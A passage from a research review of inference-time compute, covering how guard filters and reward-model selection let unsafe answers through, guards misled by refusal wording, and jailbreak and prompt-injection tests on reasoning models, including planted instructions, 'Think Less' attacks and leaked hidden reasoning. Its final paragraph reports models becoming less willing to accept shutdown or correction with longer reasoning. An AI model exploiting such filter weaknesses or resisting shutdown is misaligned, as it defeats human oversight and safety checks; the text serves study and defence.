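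InferenceGuard only approximates this policy, using a large finite penalty and a form of beam search that covers a limited number of continuations. Where the cost model can score only complete answers, a small trained network estimates the cost of unfinished ones from the policy model's internal state. In tests, the safety rate was 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, but 91.04% with Alpaca-7B, which had none. About one in eleven of Alpaca's answers was still unsafe, so the theoretical guarantee is a poor guide to how the method performs on a weak policy model.

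The guarantee also doesn't cover helpfulness, since a curt refusal will usually fit any budget. The search ranks more helpful answers higher among those that stay within the budget, but the budget can exclude long answers even when they are harmless. If the cost model assigned 0.01 to every harmless token, an undiscounted budget of 5 would run out after 500 tokens.

### How unsafe answers get through a filter

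Many systems use a simpler design in which a guard model rejects some candidates and a reward model picks the best of the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse what happens when the guard makes mistakes. They call it safety hacking when the system returns an unsafe answer that the guard accepted. If the guard rejects every candidate, the system gives no answer, which doesn't count as safety hacking.

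A guard that accepts very few unsafe answers can still lead to frequent safety hacking, because the reward model may give exactly those answers the highest scores. For example, a reward model that scores only helpfulness can give a high score to detailed instructions for a crime.

To find a lower bound on the probability of safety hacking, pick any reward score as a threshold. The system is certain to return an unsafe answer if at least one accepted unsafe answer scores above the threshold and no accepted safe answer does. With N independent samples, the probability of this is

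(1 − A)^N − (1 − A − B)^N

where A is the share of all samples that are safe, pass the filter and score above the threshold, and B is the corresponding share of unsafe samples. The best bound comes from the threshold that makes this expression largest.

Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. Then A is 0 and B is 0.01, and the system returns an unsafe answer with probability about 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500. If another 1% of samples were safe and scored above the threshold, the bound at N = 100 would fall to 0.23. The result therefore depends on whether safe or unsafe answers are more common among the highest scores.

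Selection can return an unsafe answer even when the guard and reward model have a low average error. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with one safe and one unsafe answer. The policy model gives the unsafe answer a thousandth of the time, the guard accepts both answers, and the reward model scores the unsafe one slightly higher. The guard and reward model look accurate on typical samples, but drawing about 3,000 samples gives a 95% chance of returning the unsafe answer. With eight samples the chance is only 0.8%, so errors this rare matter mainly for systems that draw very large numbers of samples.

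In a simulation, best-of-N sampling returned mostly unsafe answers when N was large, even though their scores were lower on average. Of all samples, 39% were safe and accepted by the guard, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the guard correctly rejected the rest. The accepted safe answers had an average score of 0.8 and the accepted unsafe ones 0.2, but the unsafe scores varied five times as much. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to nearly 100% at N = 8,192, because with enough samples, this wider variation made an unsafe answer likely to have the highest score.

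### The effect in real language models

Wachi and colleagues then tested the design on 714 harmful prompts. Qwen2.5-7B generated 256 answers to each, Llama Guard 3 filtered them, and the Beaver reward model ranked those that passed. The researchers used a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark to identify which of the selected answers were unsafe, treating its labels as a working standard rather than the truth.

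Among the prompts that received an answer, the share of unsafe answers rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. As N grows, the system answers more of the prompts on which a single sample would have failed the filter, and these may be harder. To control for this, the researchers compared ranking with random selection among the answers that passed the filter. Ranking produced a higher share of unsafe answers, and the gap widened as N grew, so the ranking itself made the selected answers less safe.

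They then replaced Beaver with a newer Skywork reward model and kept the same candidates, filter and safety labels. The share of unsafe answers at N = 256 fell to 6.8%, below where it had started.

| Why the system returned an unsafe answer at N = 256 | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| The filter accepted no safe answer | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe answer outranked every safe one | 11.7% | 5.3% |
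| Total, from unrounded figures | 13.4% | 6.8% |

The same filter can therefore become safer or less safe with more samples, depending on the reward model used with it. A developer who tests only the guard would miss this. Even with Beaver, the rise was only 4.3 points over a 256-fold increase in N, far below the certainty that the theory predicts for unlimited sampling under unfavourable conditions. With a different guard, ShieldGemma, the rise was even smaller.

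This experiment used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't measure the filter's effect on harmless requests. More samples can make up for a guard that rejects safe answers at random, but not for one that rejects every candidate because of a word in the request.

### A remedy that doesn't always help

To limit safety hacking, Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling. The system still filters the candidates, but then draws one at random, with higher chances for higher scores. It first caps extreme scores at fixed upper and lower limits, and then gives each accepted answer a weight of

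max((score − λ) / β, 0)

Here λ is a cut-off chosen so that the average weight is 1, and β controls how cautious the selection is. A larger β spreads the choice over more answers. The scores have a limited range, so no single answer can dominate the choice, however many samples the system draws.

This gives an upper bound on safety hacking that doesn't grow with N. If κ is the share of accepted answers that are unsafe and R is the range of the capped scores, the probability of returning an unsafe answer is at most

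κ + √((R/β) × κ × (1 − κ))

With κ at 1% and R four times β, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most 21%. That is far better than near certainty but much worse than the 1% chance from picking an accepted answer at random. The actual rate may be well below 21%.

With Beaver, the cautious rule stayed closer to random selection than ordinary ranking did. With Skywork, 8.7% of the answers the rule selected at N = 256 were unsafe, compared with 6.8% for ordinary ranking. Skywork tended to rank safe answers higher, so weakening its influence lost some of that benefit. The rule also can't detect unsafe answers that have already passed the filter. It is a reasonable precaution when a developer doesn't know how the reward model behaves at its highest scores, but measuring that behaviour on labelled answers could make it unnecessary.

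The bounds for best-of-N apply only to independent samples, so they don't cover beam search, in which earlier scores determine what the policy model writes next. Wachi and colleagues suspect that repeated steering towards high scores could make safety hacking worse, but they did not test this.

### When the guard mistakes the wording for safety

A guard model can make systematic mistakes that selection then exploits. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) found that guard models can treat the wording of a refusal as evidence of safety, even when the rest of the answer is harmful. The paper traces this to training data. In one widely used dataset, none of the 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "harmful", so a guard could learn to rely on refusal phrases rather than the rest of the answer.

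The problem was much smaller in two guards trained on a dataset with more varied safe answers, such as explanations of the risk or offers of other help. Feng and colleagues also reduced it in seven other guards, without retraining them, by suppressing a few internal components. On one test set, the average share of harmful answers that refusal wording could disguise fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards still recognised real refusals about as well as before.

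The affected models include Llama Guard 3, which Wachi and colleagues used as the filter in their experiment and Lin and Zhang used as the judge in theirs. Neither study reports how many of its answers combined refusal wording with harmful content, so the effect on their figures is unknown. A developer could check by having people read a sample of the accepted answers that contain refusal phrases.

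### Keeping more of the harm score

The filter's other weakness is that it reduces a graded harm score to a yes or no. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh keep the graded score and add a standard refusal to the candidates as a fallback. They measure how much more helpful and how much riskier each answer is than this refusal. They then solve a small optimisation problem to assign the candidates probabilities that maximise expected helpfulness while keeping expected risk within a limit.

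With the chemistry scores above and a limit of 0.3, a filter would reject both experiments and refuse every time. The optimisation selects baking soda 60% of the time and refuses the other 40%, which brings the average risk to exactly 0.3 and avoids many unnecessary refusals. With a limit of 1, the filter always selects baking soda, but the optimisation selects the toxic gas in one of every seven answers. The toxic gas scores higher for helpfulness, so including it raises the average helpfulness slightly while keeping the average risk within the limit. When a single bad answer could injure someone, a developer would also want a separate limit for each answer.

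The method doesn't need a trained reward model. Its standard form prompts the policy model to judge whether each answer is helpful and whether it could be harmful, then uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as scores. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh report that the method achieved the best balance of safety and helpfulness in 14 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. To check that the gain came from the selection rule, they also applied their rule and an ordinary threshold filter to the same Llama Guard 3 scores. Their rule recovered 81 more answers that people considered safe than the filter did at its best threshold.

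They found no increase in over-refusal on AlpacaEval either. But most of AlpacaEval's instructions don't resemble dangerous requests, so a selector could pass that check and still refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program. XSTest's harmless prompts would be a harder test of the rule.

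## Do instruction-following and open-ended answers improve with more samples?

Most requests to an assistant involve no danger. Someone might want a product description in under 80 words or a speech for a colleague's retirement party. For these requests, extra samples are worth generating only if the text gets better. A program can count the words in the description, but a reader has to judge whether the speech is good.

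### Instructions that a program can check

Instructions about length, format and required words resemble coding tasks because a program can check the answer. Like a set of test cases, a word counter accepts every answer that follows the length rule and rejects the rest.

If a policy model follows all the instructions in a prompt half of the time, at least one of eight samples will comply 99.6% of the time, and a checker will find it. But if a learned judge scores a compliant answer above a non-compliant one in 60% of pairs, and its scores follow bell curves, best-of-8 returns a compliant answer only slightly more than 60% of the time. If the judge ranks 70% of pairs correctly, this rises to about three-quarters.

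Real judges have accuracies in this range. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, tested how often several judges could pick which of two answers to an IFEval prompt followed the instructions. Guessing would score 50%. All the judges in the table started from the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Judge | Accuracy on IFEval pairs |
|---|---|
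| Language model that compares the two answers in writing | 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one written judgement | 59.8% |
| Reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements with the worst half removed | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement with a reference answer | 75.9% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 56.0% on the same kind of pairs. Giving DeepSeek-GRM a reference answer raised its accuracy on mathematics from 68.8% to 97.5%, but helped much less on these pairs. This is probably because a judge can easily compare two final numbers, but still has to count the words in a letter even when it has a sample letter of the right length. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest giving such judges a code interpreter for rules that involve counting or matching patterns.

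A developer can therefore discard the drafts that fail the check and rank the rest with a reward model. This works like a safety filter followed by a helpfulness score, but without the filter's mistakes. However, someone has to turn the request into a program, which is easy for "under 80 words" but not for "keep it short". If a language model writes the check, it may misunderstand the user.

The room for improvement is also shrinking. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters that already followed every instruction in 84.8% of IFEval's prompts, so even perfect selection could add at most 15.2 points.

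Their experiment gives some idea of how learned judges affect how well a model follows checkable instructions, although it used the judges to train the model, not to select among its answers. For each training prompt, the policy model wrote eight answers, a judge ranked them in a tournament, and training made the higher-ranked answers more likely. Li and colleagues repeated this with four judges and then tested the policy model without any judge.

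| Judge used in training | IFEval, all instructions followed | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.8% | 39.6% | 15.2% |
| Trained only on which answer people preferred | 83.7% | 40.5% | 19.2% |
| RC-GRPO | 83.6% | 40.2% | 18.9% |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1% | 40.4% | 19.7% |
| EnGRICH | 87.1% | 42.8% | 21.4% |

The last three judges were also trained on written human critiques. Compliance fell slightly with three of the four judges, by at most seven of IFEval's 541 prompts, which could easily be chance. All four improved creative writing. A judge's highest-rated answer out of eight is evidently no more likely to have the right number of paragraphs unless the judge was trained to check for that. A developer who wants compliance should therefore check for it directly.

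### Sixteen answers to an open-ended request

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the clearest tests of best-of-N for requests without a checker. An NVIDIA-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote up to 16 answers to each Arena-Hard prompt, and an NVIDIA reward model of the same size picked one. The score is the win rate against a fixed opponent model.

| System | Arena-Hard score | 95% confidence interval |
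|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 85.0 | 83.5 to 86.5 |
| Best-of-2 | 86.4 | 84.6 to 88.1 |
| Best-of-16 | 88.5 | 87.3 to 90.0 |

The intervals for 2 and 16 samples overlap. This doesn't rule out a real difference, but if the two results were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of 2.1 points or more about 6% of the time. The gain of 3.5 points over a single greedy answer is more certain, and is similar to the gain of slightly over 3 points that Zhang and colleagues found on AlpacaEval with STAIR.

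The improvement is small. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a rise from 85.0% to 88.5% against the same opponent means that best-of-16 would beat a single answer in roughly 58% of direct comparisons. It would win 94% according to the scores of the reward model that selected the answers, so most of the improvement in those scores did not appear in the benchmark judge's preferences.

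The result is also weak evidence that gains transfer from mathematics and coding. Wang and colleagues say that mathematics, coding and logic problems are "highly represented in Arena Hard". One prompt they quote is about how memory affects the speed of a program on Amazon's servers. If best-of-16 picked better programs but no better prose, the overall score would still rise. Separate scores for technical and other prompts would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only the total. Wang and colleagues also tested larger values of N only on Arena-Hard, which they chose as their hardest benchmark, and not on AlpacaEval's simpler questions.

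### Editing the drafts as well as choosing among them

Best-of-N can't combine the opening of one speech with the ending of another, or correct a mistake that all 16 drafts share. Wang and colleagues therefore trained two more models, one to comment on a draft and one to revise it based on those comments.

The feedback and edit models were both trained on human work. More than 7,000 people wrote comments of two to ten sentences on how helpful an answer was, and other people edited answers to address the comments. The edit model at first returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the comments described clear faults, because human editors also leave most words alone. Further training with a reward model that penalised unchanged and off-topic edits fixed this.

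In the basic version, the comment model writes ten comments on one draft. The system drops any that call the draft perfectly helpful and passes up to three of the rest to the edit model. Larger versions use more drafts or more comments, and the reward model picks the best edited answer.

| System | Arena-Hard score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One draft, edited | 87.0 | 85.5 to 88.7 |
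| 16 drafts, each edited | 90.2 | 88.6 to 91.4 |
| 8 drafts with 16 useful comments each, edited | 91.0 | 90.0 to 92.2 |
| The same, with a newer model as selector | 92.7 | 91.5 to 93.6 |

The 16 drafts that were edited are the same ones that best-of-16 chose from, and the same reward model selected the winner. Editing raised the score from 88.5 to 90.2, which suggests that best-of-16 was limited partly by the lack of a really good draft. Wang and colleagues noticed that their reward model did not always pick the best answer, and replacing it added another 1.7 points, as much as editing had. They made this change after their first experiments and tested it on the same benchmark, so the final score may be slightly too high. The best-of-16 score of 88.5 came from the old selector, so comparing it with 92.7 overstates the benefit of editing.

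Wang and colleagues also seem to underestimate the computation the system needs. They say that the version that scored 91.0 generates about 16 times as many tokens as a single answer, much like best-of-16. The eight drafts and eight edits alone come to 16 answers, but the system also writes 64 comments on each draft to get 16 useful ones, keeping those with the most words such as "however", "lack" and "improve". Human comments in the training data average 438 characters, and the model's answers to another set of general prompts average 2,200. If the generated comments are as long as the human ones, the 512 comments on eight drafts would contain as much text as about 100 answers.

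Editing uses so much compute that the fair comparison would be with best-of-100 or more. Three doublings of N, from 2 to 16, added 2.1 points. If three more added as much, best-of-128 would score 90.6, close to the 91.0 from editing. Nobody has tested this, and it assumes that over-optimisation doesn't set in first.

Running the drafts in parallel, and likewise the comments and the edits, limits how much longer the user waits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the process takes about twice as long as a single answer.

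They also trained the original model on the system's edited answers to about 22,000 prompts. Its single answers, without search, then scored 88.4, practically the same as best-of-16. Selection did improve the answers, but the gain was small enough for one round of ordinary fine-tuning to match. For a busy service, this strengthens the case for training.

EnGRICH extends this approach to a newer version of Arena-Hard with 500 hard prompts. A policy model, either Qwen3 32B or Ministral 3 14B, writes eight answers, which the judge compares in pairs in a knockout tournament. The judge finds the winner in seven comparisons, then uses two more to find a runner-up among the three answers that lost directly to the winner. The judge then writes a critique of the two finalists, and the policy model produces one final answer, changing only what the judge criticised.

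For both policy models, the final answers improved more over direct answers with EnGRICH's judge than with any of the three rival judges. Li and colleagues say this measures the whole procedure of sampling, selection and editing. They did not report how the tournament winners would have scored without editing, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of drawing more samples. It does show that a better judge improves the outcome when the eight initial drafts stay the same.

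### How much a judge's accuracy allows

Selection depends on how often the judge agrees with readers, and judges agree with readers less often on creative writing than on general-purpose answers. Li and colleagues tested their own judges and a range of others on two sets of human preferences about writing. The judges agreed with people on 57% to 70% of the 2,480 comparisons of Reddit stories in LitBench, and on 53% to 65% of 1,959 pairs from a benchmark of writing quality. The same judges agreed with people on 71% to 79% of general-purpose pairs. Readers disagree with each other about stories, so no judge could reach 100%, but a judge that disagrees with readers a third of the time will often pass over the story they would have liked best.

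A simple model turns these accuracies into gains. Assume that the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, and that the judge's errors do too. If the judge picks the better of two answers with probability a, best-of-N achieves a fixed share of the improvement that a perfect judge would get from the same samples:

share = sin(π × (a − 0.5))

where the angle is in radians.

| Judge's accuracy on pairs | Share of the possible gain | Best-of-16 does as well as a perfect judge with |
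|---|---|---|
| 55% | 16% | fewer than 2 samples |
| 65% | 45% | about 3 samples |
| 75% | 71% | about 6 samples |
| 90% | 95% | about 13 samples |

If a judge picks the better of two pieces of writing about 65% of the time, as the better judges did, using it to choose from 16 drafts of a story gives about the same improvement as using a perfect judge to choose from three. This estimate is probably optimistic because it ignores over-optimisation, and because the test pairs came from many different writers or models, which makes them easier to tell apart than drafts from one model.

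Accuracy also varies between tests. RMB, a benchmark presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, resembles best-of-N selection more closely than most. Liu, Wang and colleagues say it covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that the judge must pick the best of two answers for some prompts and of more than two for others. They compare results on RMB with those on the older Reward Bench, which uses only pairs.

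| Judge | Reward Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 94.1% | 60.2% |
| Nemotron-4 Reward, 340B | 92.0% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B, one judgement | 86.0% | 69.0% |

The first three judges rank in the opposite order on RMB and Reward Bench. A developer who picked the judge with the highest Reward Bench score would have chosen the worst of the four on RMB. RMB also tests judges only on stored answers, so it doesn't measure how good the selected answer would be if a particular policy model wrote the candidates.

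RewardBench 2, which Li and colleagues used, is similarly strict. The judge compares the best answer with three others and gets credit only if it prefers the best one every time. EnGRICH's judges got 65% and 60% on this test, compared with 77% and 78% on ordinary pairs from HelpSteer3's preference data. The prompts differ too, so the stricter scoring explains only part of the gap. But best-of-N also requires the judge to prefer the best answer to every other, since a single overrated draft is enough to displace it.

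### Spending the extra compute on the judge

If the judge is the weak point, extra computation might help more with judging than with writing more drafts. An ordinary reward model can't use it, because it gives the same answer the same score every time. Liu, Wang and colleagues developed DeepSeek-GRM, which generates its judgments as text. It takes in all the candidates and generates the principles that matter for the request, a critique of each answer, and a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each.

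Sampling makes each judgement slightly different, so one might focus on accuracy and another on tone. The system repeats the judging with the candidates shuffled and adds up the scores. If two letters get 7 and 7, then 8 and 7, then 7 and 6, they tie in the first judgement, but the first letter wins overall by 22 to 20. Another reward model can estimate which judgements are sound, and the system then counts only the better half.

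The table gives the average accuracy over four sets of results from tests of reward models, which included RMB.

| Judgements per decision | Simple addition | Only the better half count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

Most of the benefit from simple addition comes from the first eight judgements. The starting point is also low because the repeated judgements use sampling. A single greedy judgement scored 69.9%, and 32 judgements beat it by only 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the filter.

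On Reward Bench, 32 judgements from the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5%, about the same as one judgement from the 671-billion-parameter version (88.4%). Liu, Wang and colleagues present this as a case where repeated judging beats a larger model, but the comparison favours the small model because the larger one was trained on less data and without the reinforcement learning that the small one received.

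The bell-curve calculation suggests that going from one sampled judgement to 32 would improve best-of-8 about as much as adding four more drafts, or seven or eight with the filter. This treats the benchmark averages as accuracies on pairs, which is only roughly true. Adding drafts appears to take less compute, since each of the 32 judgements involves writing about every candidate. But it also raises the risk of over-optimisation, which better judging reduces. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested only the judge and leave scaling the judge and the policy model together to future work.

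Their results also show that the best judge depends on the kind of request. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model from the same Gemma model, using the same data where the format allowed. It beat a single DeepSeek-GRM judgement by 66.7% to 59.8% on pairs with a verifiable answer, but lost by 57.9% to 69.0% on RMB, which has no answer key. A selector that works well on mathematics can therefore be a poor choice for tasks such as writing letters, even after training on general preferences.

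### When the selector and the judge share a bias

Much of a measured gain can come from a bias that the selector and judge share. Suppose that the quality and length of a model's answers are unrelated and that the selector weights them equally. The answer it picks from 16 will then be, on average, 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in both quality and length. A judge that scores only quality would measure a gain of 1.25, while one that also counts length, as the selector does, would measure 2.5, half of it from length. If the selector scored only length, the answers would not improve in quality, but the second judge would still measure a gain of almost 1.8.

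AlpacaEval corrects for length, but it can't correct for every other bias that two models might share, such as a bias toward headings or a confident tone. Wang and colleagues' tests of editing a single draft show how much two benchmarks' results can differ for the same change.

| Treatment of a single draft | Average length in characters | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
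| None | 2,200 | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Trained comment and edit models | 2,614 | 62.8 | 87.0 |
| The original model comments and edits | 3,587 | 64.6 | 84.6 |
| Edit model that gets no comments | 2,534 | 67.4 | 84.5 |

Editing without comments was the best treatment on AlpacaEval, where it added almost ten points, but it added nothing on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the questions. AlpacaEval's questions are simple, such as how US states got their names, and general polish may be enough to improve the answers, while a hard technical question needs specific criticism. That is plausible, but the results would look the same if AlpacaEval's judge favored the edit model's style.

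Varying the style of the answers can expose such a bias. RM-Bench, another test that Li and colleagues used, has three versions of each correct and each incorrect answer: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. The judge compares every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one, making nine comparisons. A judge that relied only on style would get three right and three wrong, and would have to guess at the three in which the styles match.

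A judge can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to measure how much their judges' critiques overlapped with human critiques of the same answers. The critique matched the human arguments poorly in 17% of the Gemma version's correct choices and 28% of the smaller Qwen version's. Some of these critiques may still be sound, because the human critiques may leave out valid reasons. The others matter because a judge that relies on a superficial feature makes over-optimisation more likely.

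Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5, which had no part in selecting the answers, for the final grading on Arena-Hard. They gave it each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the answer that comes first, and instructed it to value concise answers. These precautions remove the obvious biases, but two language models can still share a preference that nobody has thought to control for.

Human readers are the better check, and Wang and colleagues ran a small human evaluation. For each of 50 general prompts, three annotators compared a single answer with one from the full system of drafts, comments and edits. On the 44 prompts with valid answers, the system's answer was better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time. The annotators mentioned accuracy, coherence and conciseness as the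 main improvements, so they weren't simply rewarding length. But they saw no difference on nearly half of the prompts, even though the system may have generated as much text as 100 answers for each one. The comparison also didn't include best-of-16, so it doesn't show whether readers would notice the benefit of selection alone.

### Beam search has hardly been tried

There is very little evidence on beam search for any of these requests. STAIR's search gained as much on AlpacaEval as best-of-N did, and GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN's answers to those of best-of-128. HelpSteer3, EnGRICH and DeepSeek-GRM all work with finished answers. OpenPRM, also presented at ICLR in 2025, aimed to train a PRM for open-ended answers, so the tool that beam search needs is at least under development. Liu, Wang and colleagues think that DeepSeek-GRM could score unfinished answers too. They base this on its performance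 on a set of reasoning tests that consists mainly of mathematics, which is weak evidence that it could score a half-written speech.

For checkable instructions, a program could sometimes guide beam search without a PRM. If a draft contains a forbidden word or exceeds an 80-word limit, nothing added later can fix it, so the search can drop it immediately. Other rules can only be checked once the draft is finished. If a draft lacks a required closing phrase, for example, the phrase may still come. Checking unfinished drafts against these rules gives no reason to prefer one over another, so beam search has no advantage over best-of-N.

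Open-ended writing mostly resembles the second kind. An odd first line can be the best part of a story once the ending explains it, but a search that drops odd openings early would discard that story. Judges that agree with readers on only 53% to 70% of finished pieces are unlikely to do better on a first paragraph.

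## Does choosing among answers do more for safety than letting the model think longer?

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write a long chain of reasoning before every answer. A developer with extra compute can let the model reason even longer, or have it write several answers and select one.

### What longer reasoning did in OpenAI's tests

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned while under attack. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what to expect.

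In the simplest tests, an attacker added text to mathematics problems to make the model answer either 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. The attacker could write anything between two tags, and the prompt told the model to ignore everything between them. One attack used many worked examples that all gave the attacker's answer. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. When the target was seven times the correct answer, the success rate first rose with compute, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instruction and more to reject it.

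| Task | Effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| Mathematics with a passage to ignore | Attacks mostly succeeded less often, in many cases almost never |
| Answering a question from a web page with planted instructions | Attack success fell to zero in most settings |
| Forbidden requests under 35 known jailbreaks | Safety scores rose almost steadily |
| Forbidden requests reworded into the past tense | No clear benefit |
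| Forbidden requests that an automated attacker rewrites | Little benefit |

In the first two tasks, the prompt contains a clear rule or question, and anyone can tell whether the attack worked. Zaremba and colleagues say that to respond safely, a model must be able to tell the parts of a prompt apart, a safety rule must exist, and the model must know the rule and apply it to unfamiliar cases. They claim only that longer reasoning helps a model apply the rule to unfamiliar cases.

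For the known jailbreaks, the researchers used goodness@0.1, a stricter version of the goodness score. They combined each of 60 StrongReject prompts that violate OpenAI's policies with all 35 jailbreaks. For each prompt, they averaged the goodness of only the worst tenth of the answers, then averaged the results across prompts. If a model refuses a prompt under 31 jailbreaks and helps fully under four, its ordinary average on that prompt is 0.89, but its goodness@0.1 is zero. The metric approximates the results of an attack by someone who knows which jailbreaks work best for each request. STAIR's score of 0.94 is an ordinary average over two jailbreaks, so it could hide this kind of weakness.

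Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They searched until they had 20 successful prompts per level. Zaremba and colleagues then tried those prompts on the other levels.

| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
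| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest reasoning level took twice as many attempts to break as the lowest. The share of prompts that also worked at another level hardly falls after level 3. That share probably exaggerates the difference between levels 1 and 5, because the prompts tested on level 1 had already worked against more reasoning, while a quarter of those tested on level 5 had worked only against level 1.

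### Where longer reasoning did not help

The automated attacker could reword a forbidden request in any way that still drew out relevant information. For example, it turned a question about hiding a suicide plan from crisis helplines into a request for an educational comparison of online privacy tools. A helpful answer to the reworded question is also relevant to the original, so the StrongReject evaluator can score it as harmful even though OpenAI's policy allows it. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

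Zaremba and colleagues blame the mismatch between the evaluator and the policy, not a lack of robustness. The printed examples support this, though they don't show how many of the successes were equally harmless.

An attacker can also use a prompt designed to get the model to reason only briefly, which is called a "Think Less" attack. This worked well on o1-mini but much less well on o1-preview. Best-of-N with a fixed N doesn't have this weakness, because the surrounding software sets the number of samples and the prompt can't change it.

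At every requested reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on typical ones. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, and warn that attackers could cause these on purpose. Harder prompts may also explain the pattern, since they would lead to both more reasoning and more mistakes.

### The same test on open models

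Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment with 12 open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. To control the length of the reasoning, they cut it off at a token limit and prompted the model for its final answer. If a model began to finish before the limit, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

| Test | Model | 100 reasoning tokens | 16,000 reasoning tokens |
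|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores an instruction planted in a document | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| Keeps a secret from its prompt | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| Refuses a harmful request | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |

The other models' refusal rates on harmful requests also changed little. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains in the first two tests to the prompts, which explicitly told the models what not to do. More reasoning gave the models more opportunity to identify and follow those instructions. For harmful requests, the researchers suggest that ambiguity limits what reasoning can achieve.

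They describe this as consistent with OpenAI's findings, which is only partly true. It matches the results for rewritten requests, but o1's goodness@0.1 clearly improved with more reasoning. One possible reason for the difference is that Zaremba and colleagues kept only prompts that violate a policy the o1 models had learned in training. Another is that the forced "Wait" lengthens the reasoning without necessarily making it more useful.

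Other evidence also suggests that a stated rule matters. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports that with a refusal policy in its prompt, the model reasons about the policy, refuses far more harmful requests and is more precise about which ones it refuses. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave programming agents reports of bugs that did not exist, so the right response was to change nothing. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect than increasing reasoning effort.

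### When longer reasoning makes things worse

In their main tests, Wu and colleagues scored only the final answer. They then checked whether the reasoning itself contained a secret, a planted instruction or harmful content, which matters if an attacker can read the reasoning. When models reasoned longer, they did worse on every check. Robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On harmful requests, models' robustness fell by 20 to 40 percentage points.

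They explain this with the formula for repeated attempts, treating each token as one attempt. If every token has a one in ten thousand chance of revealing something forbidden, a 100-token reasoning chain has about a 1% chance of doing so, and a 16,000-token chain has about an 80% chance. How much this matters depends on the attack. A leaked secret does harm as soon as someone reads it, but a planted instruction does no harm if the model repeats it in its reasoning and then ignores it.

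Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the danger if the model can use tools while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write tool calls into their reasoning. One model, Phi-4-reasoning, avoided unsafe calls every time with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

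Best-of-N has a similar problem, because its rejected drafts are also hidden text. If each draft independently had a 13% chance of making an unsafe tool call, at least one of eight drafts would make such a call 67% of the time. Even if the reward model picked the safest draft, a rejected one could already have deleted a file. A developer would have to block real tool calls until after the selection.

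Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning leads to worse results. Their safety questions included whether a model would accept being switched off. As the reasoning grew longer, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and stayed at around 71% for DeepSeek-R1. These are multiple-choice answers about an imagined situation, and Sonnet 4 often questioned in its reasoning whether its preference was real, so they are weak evidence of what the model would do. Most of the other safety tasks showed flat or noisy trends. Several models did worse on questions about accepting correction with some reasoning than with none, but further reasoning made little difference.

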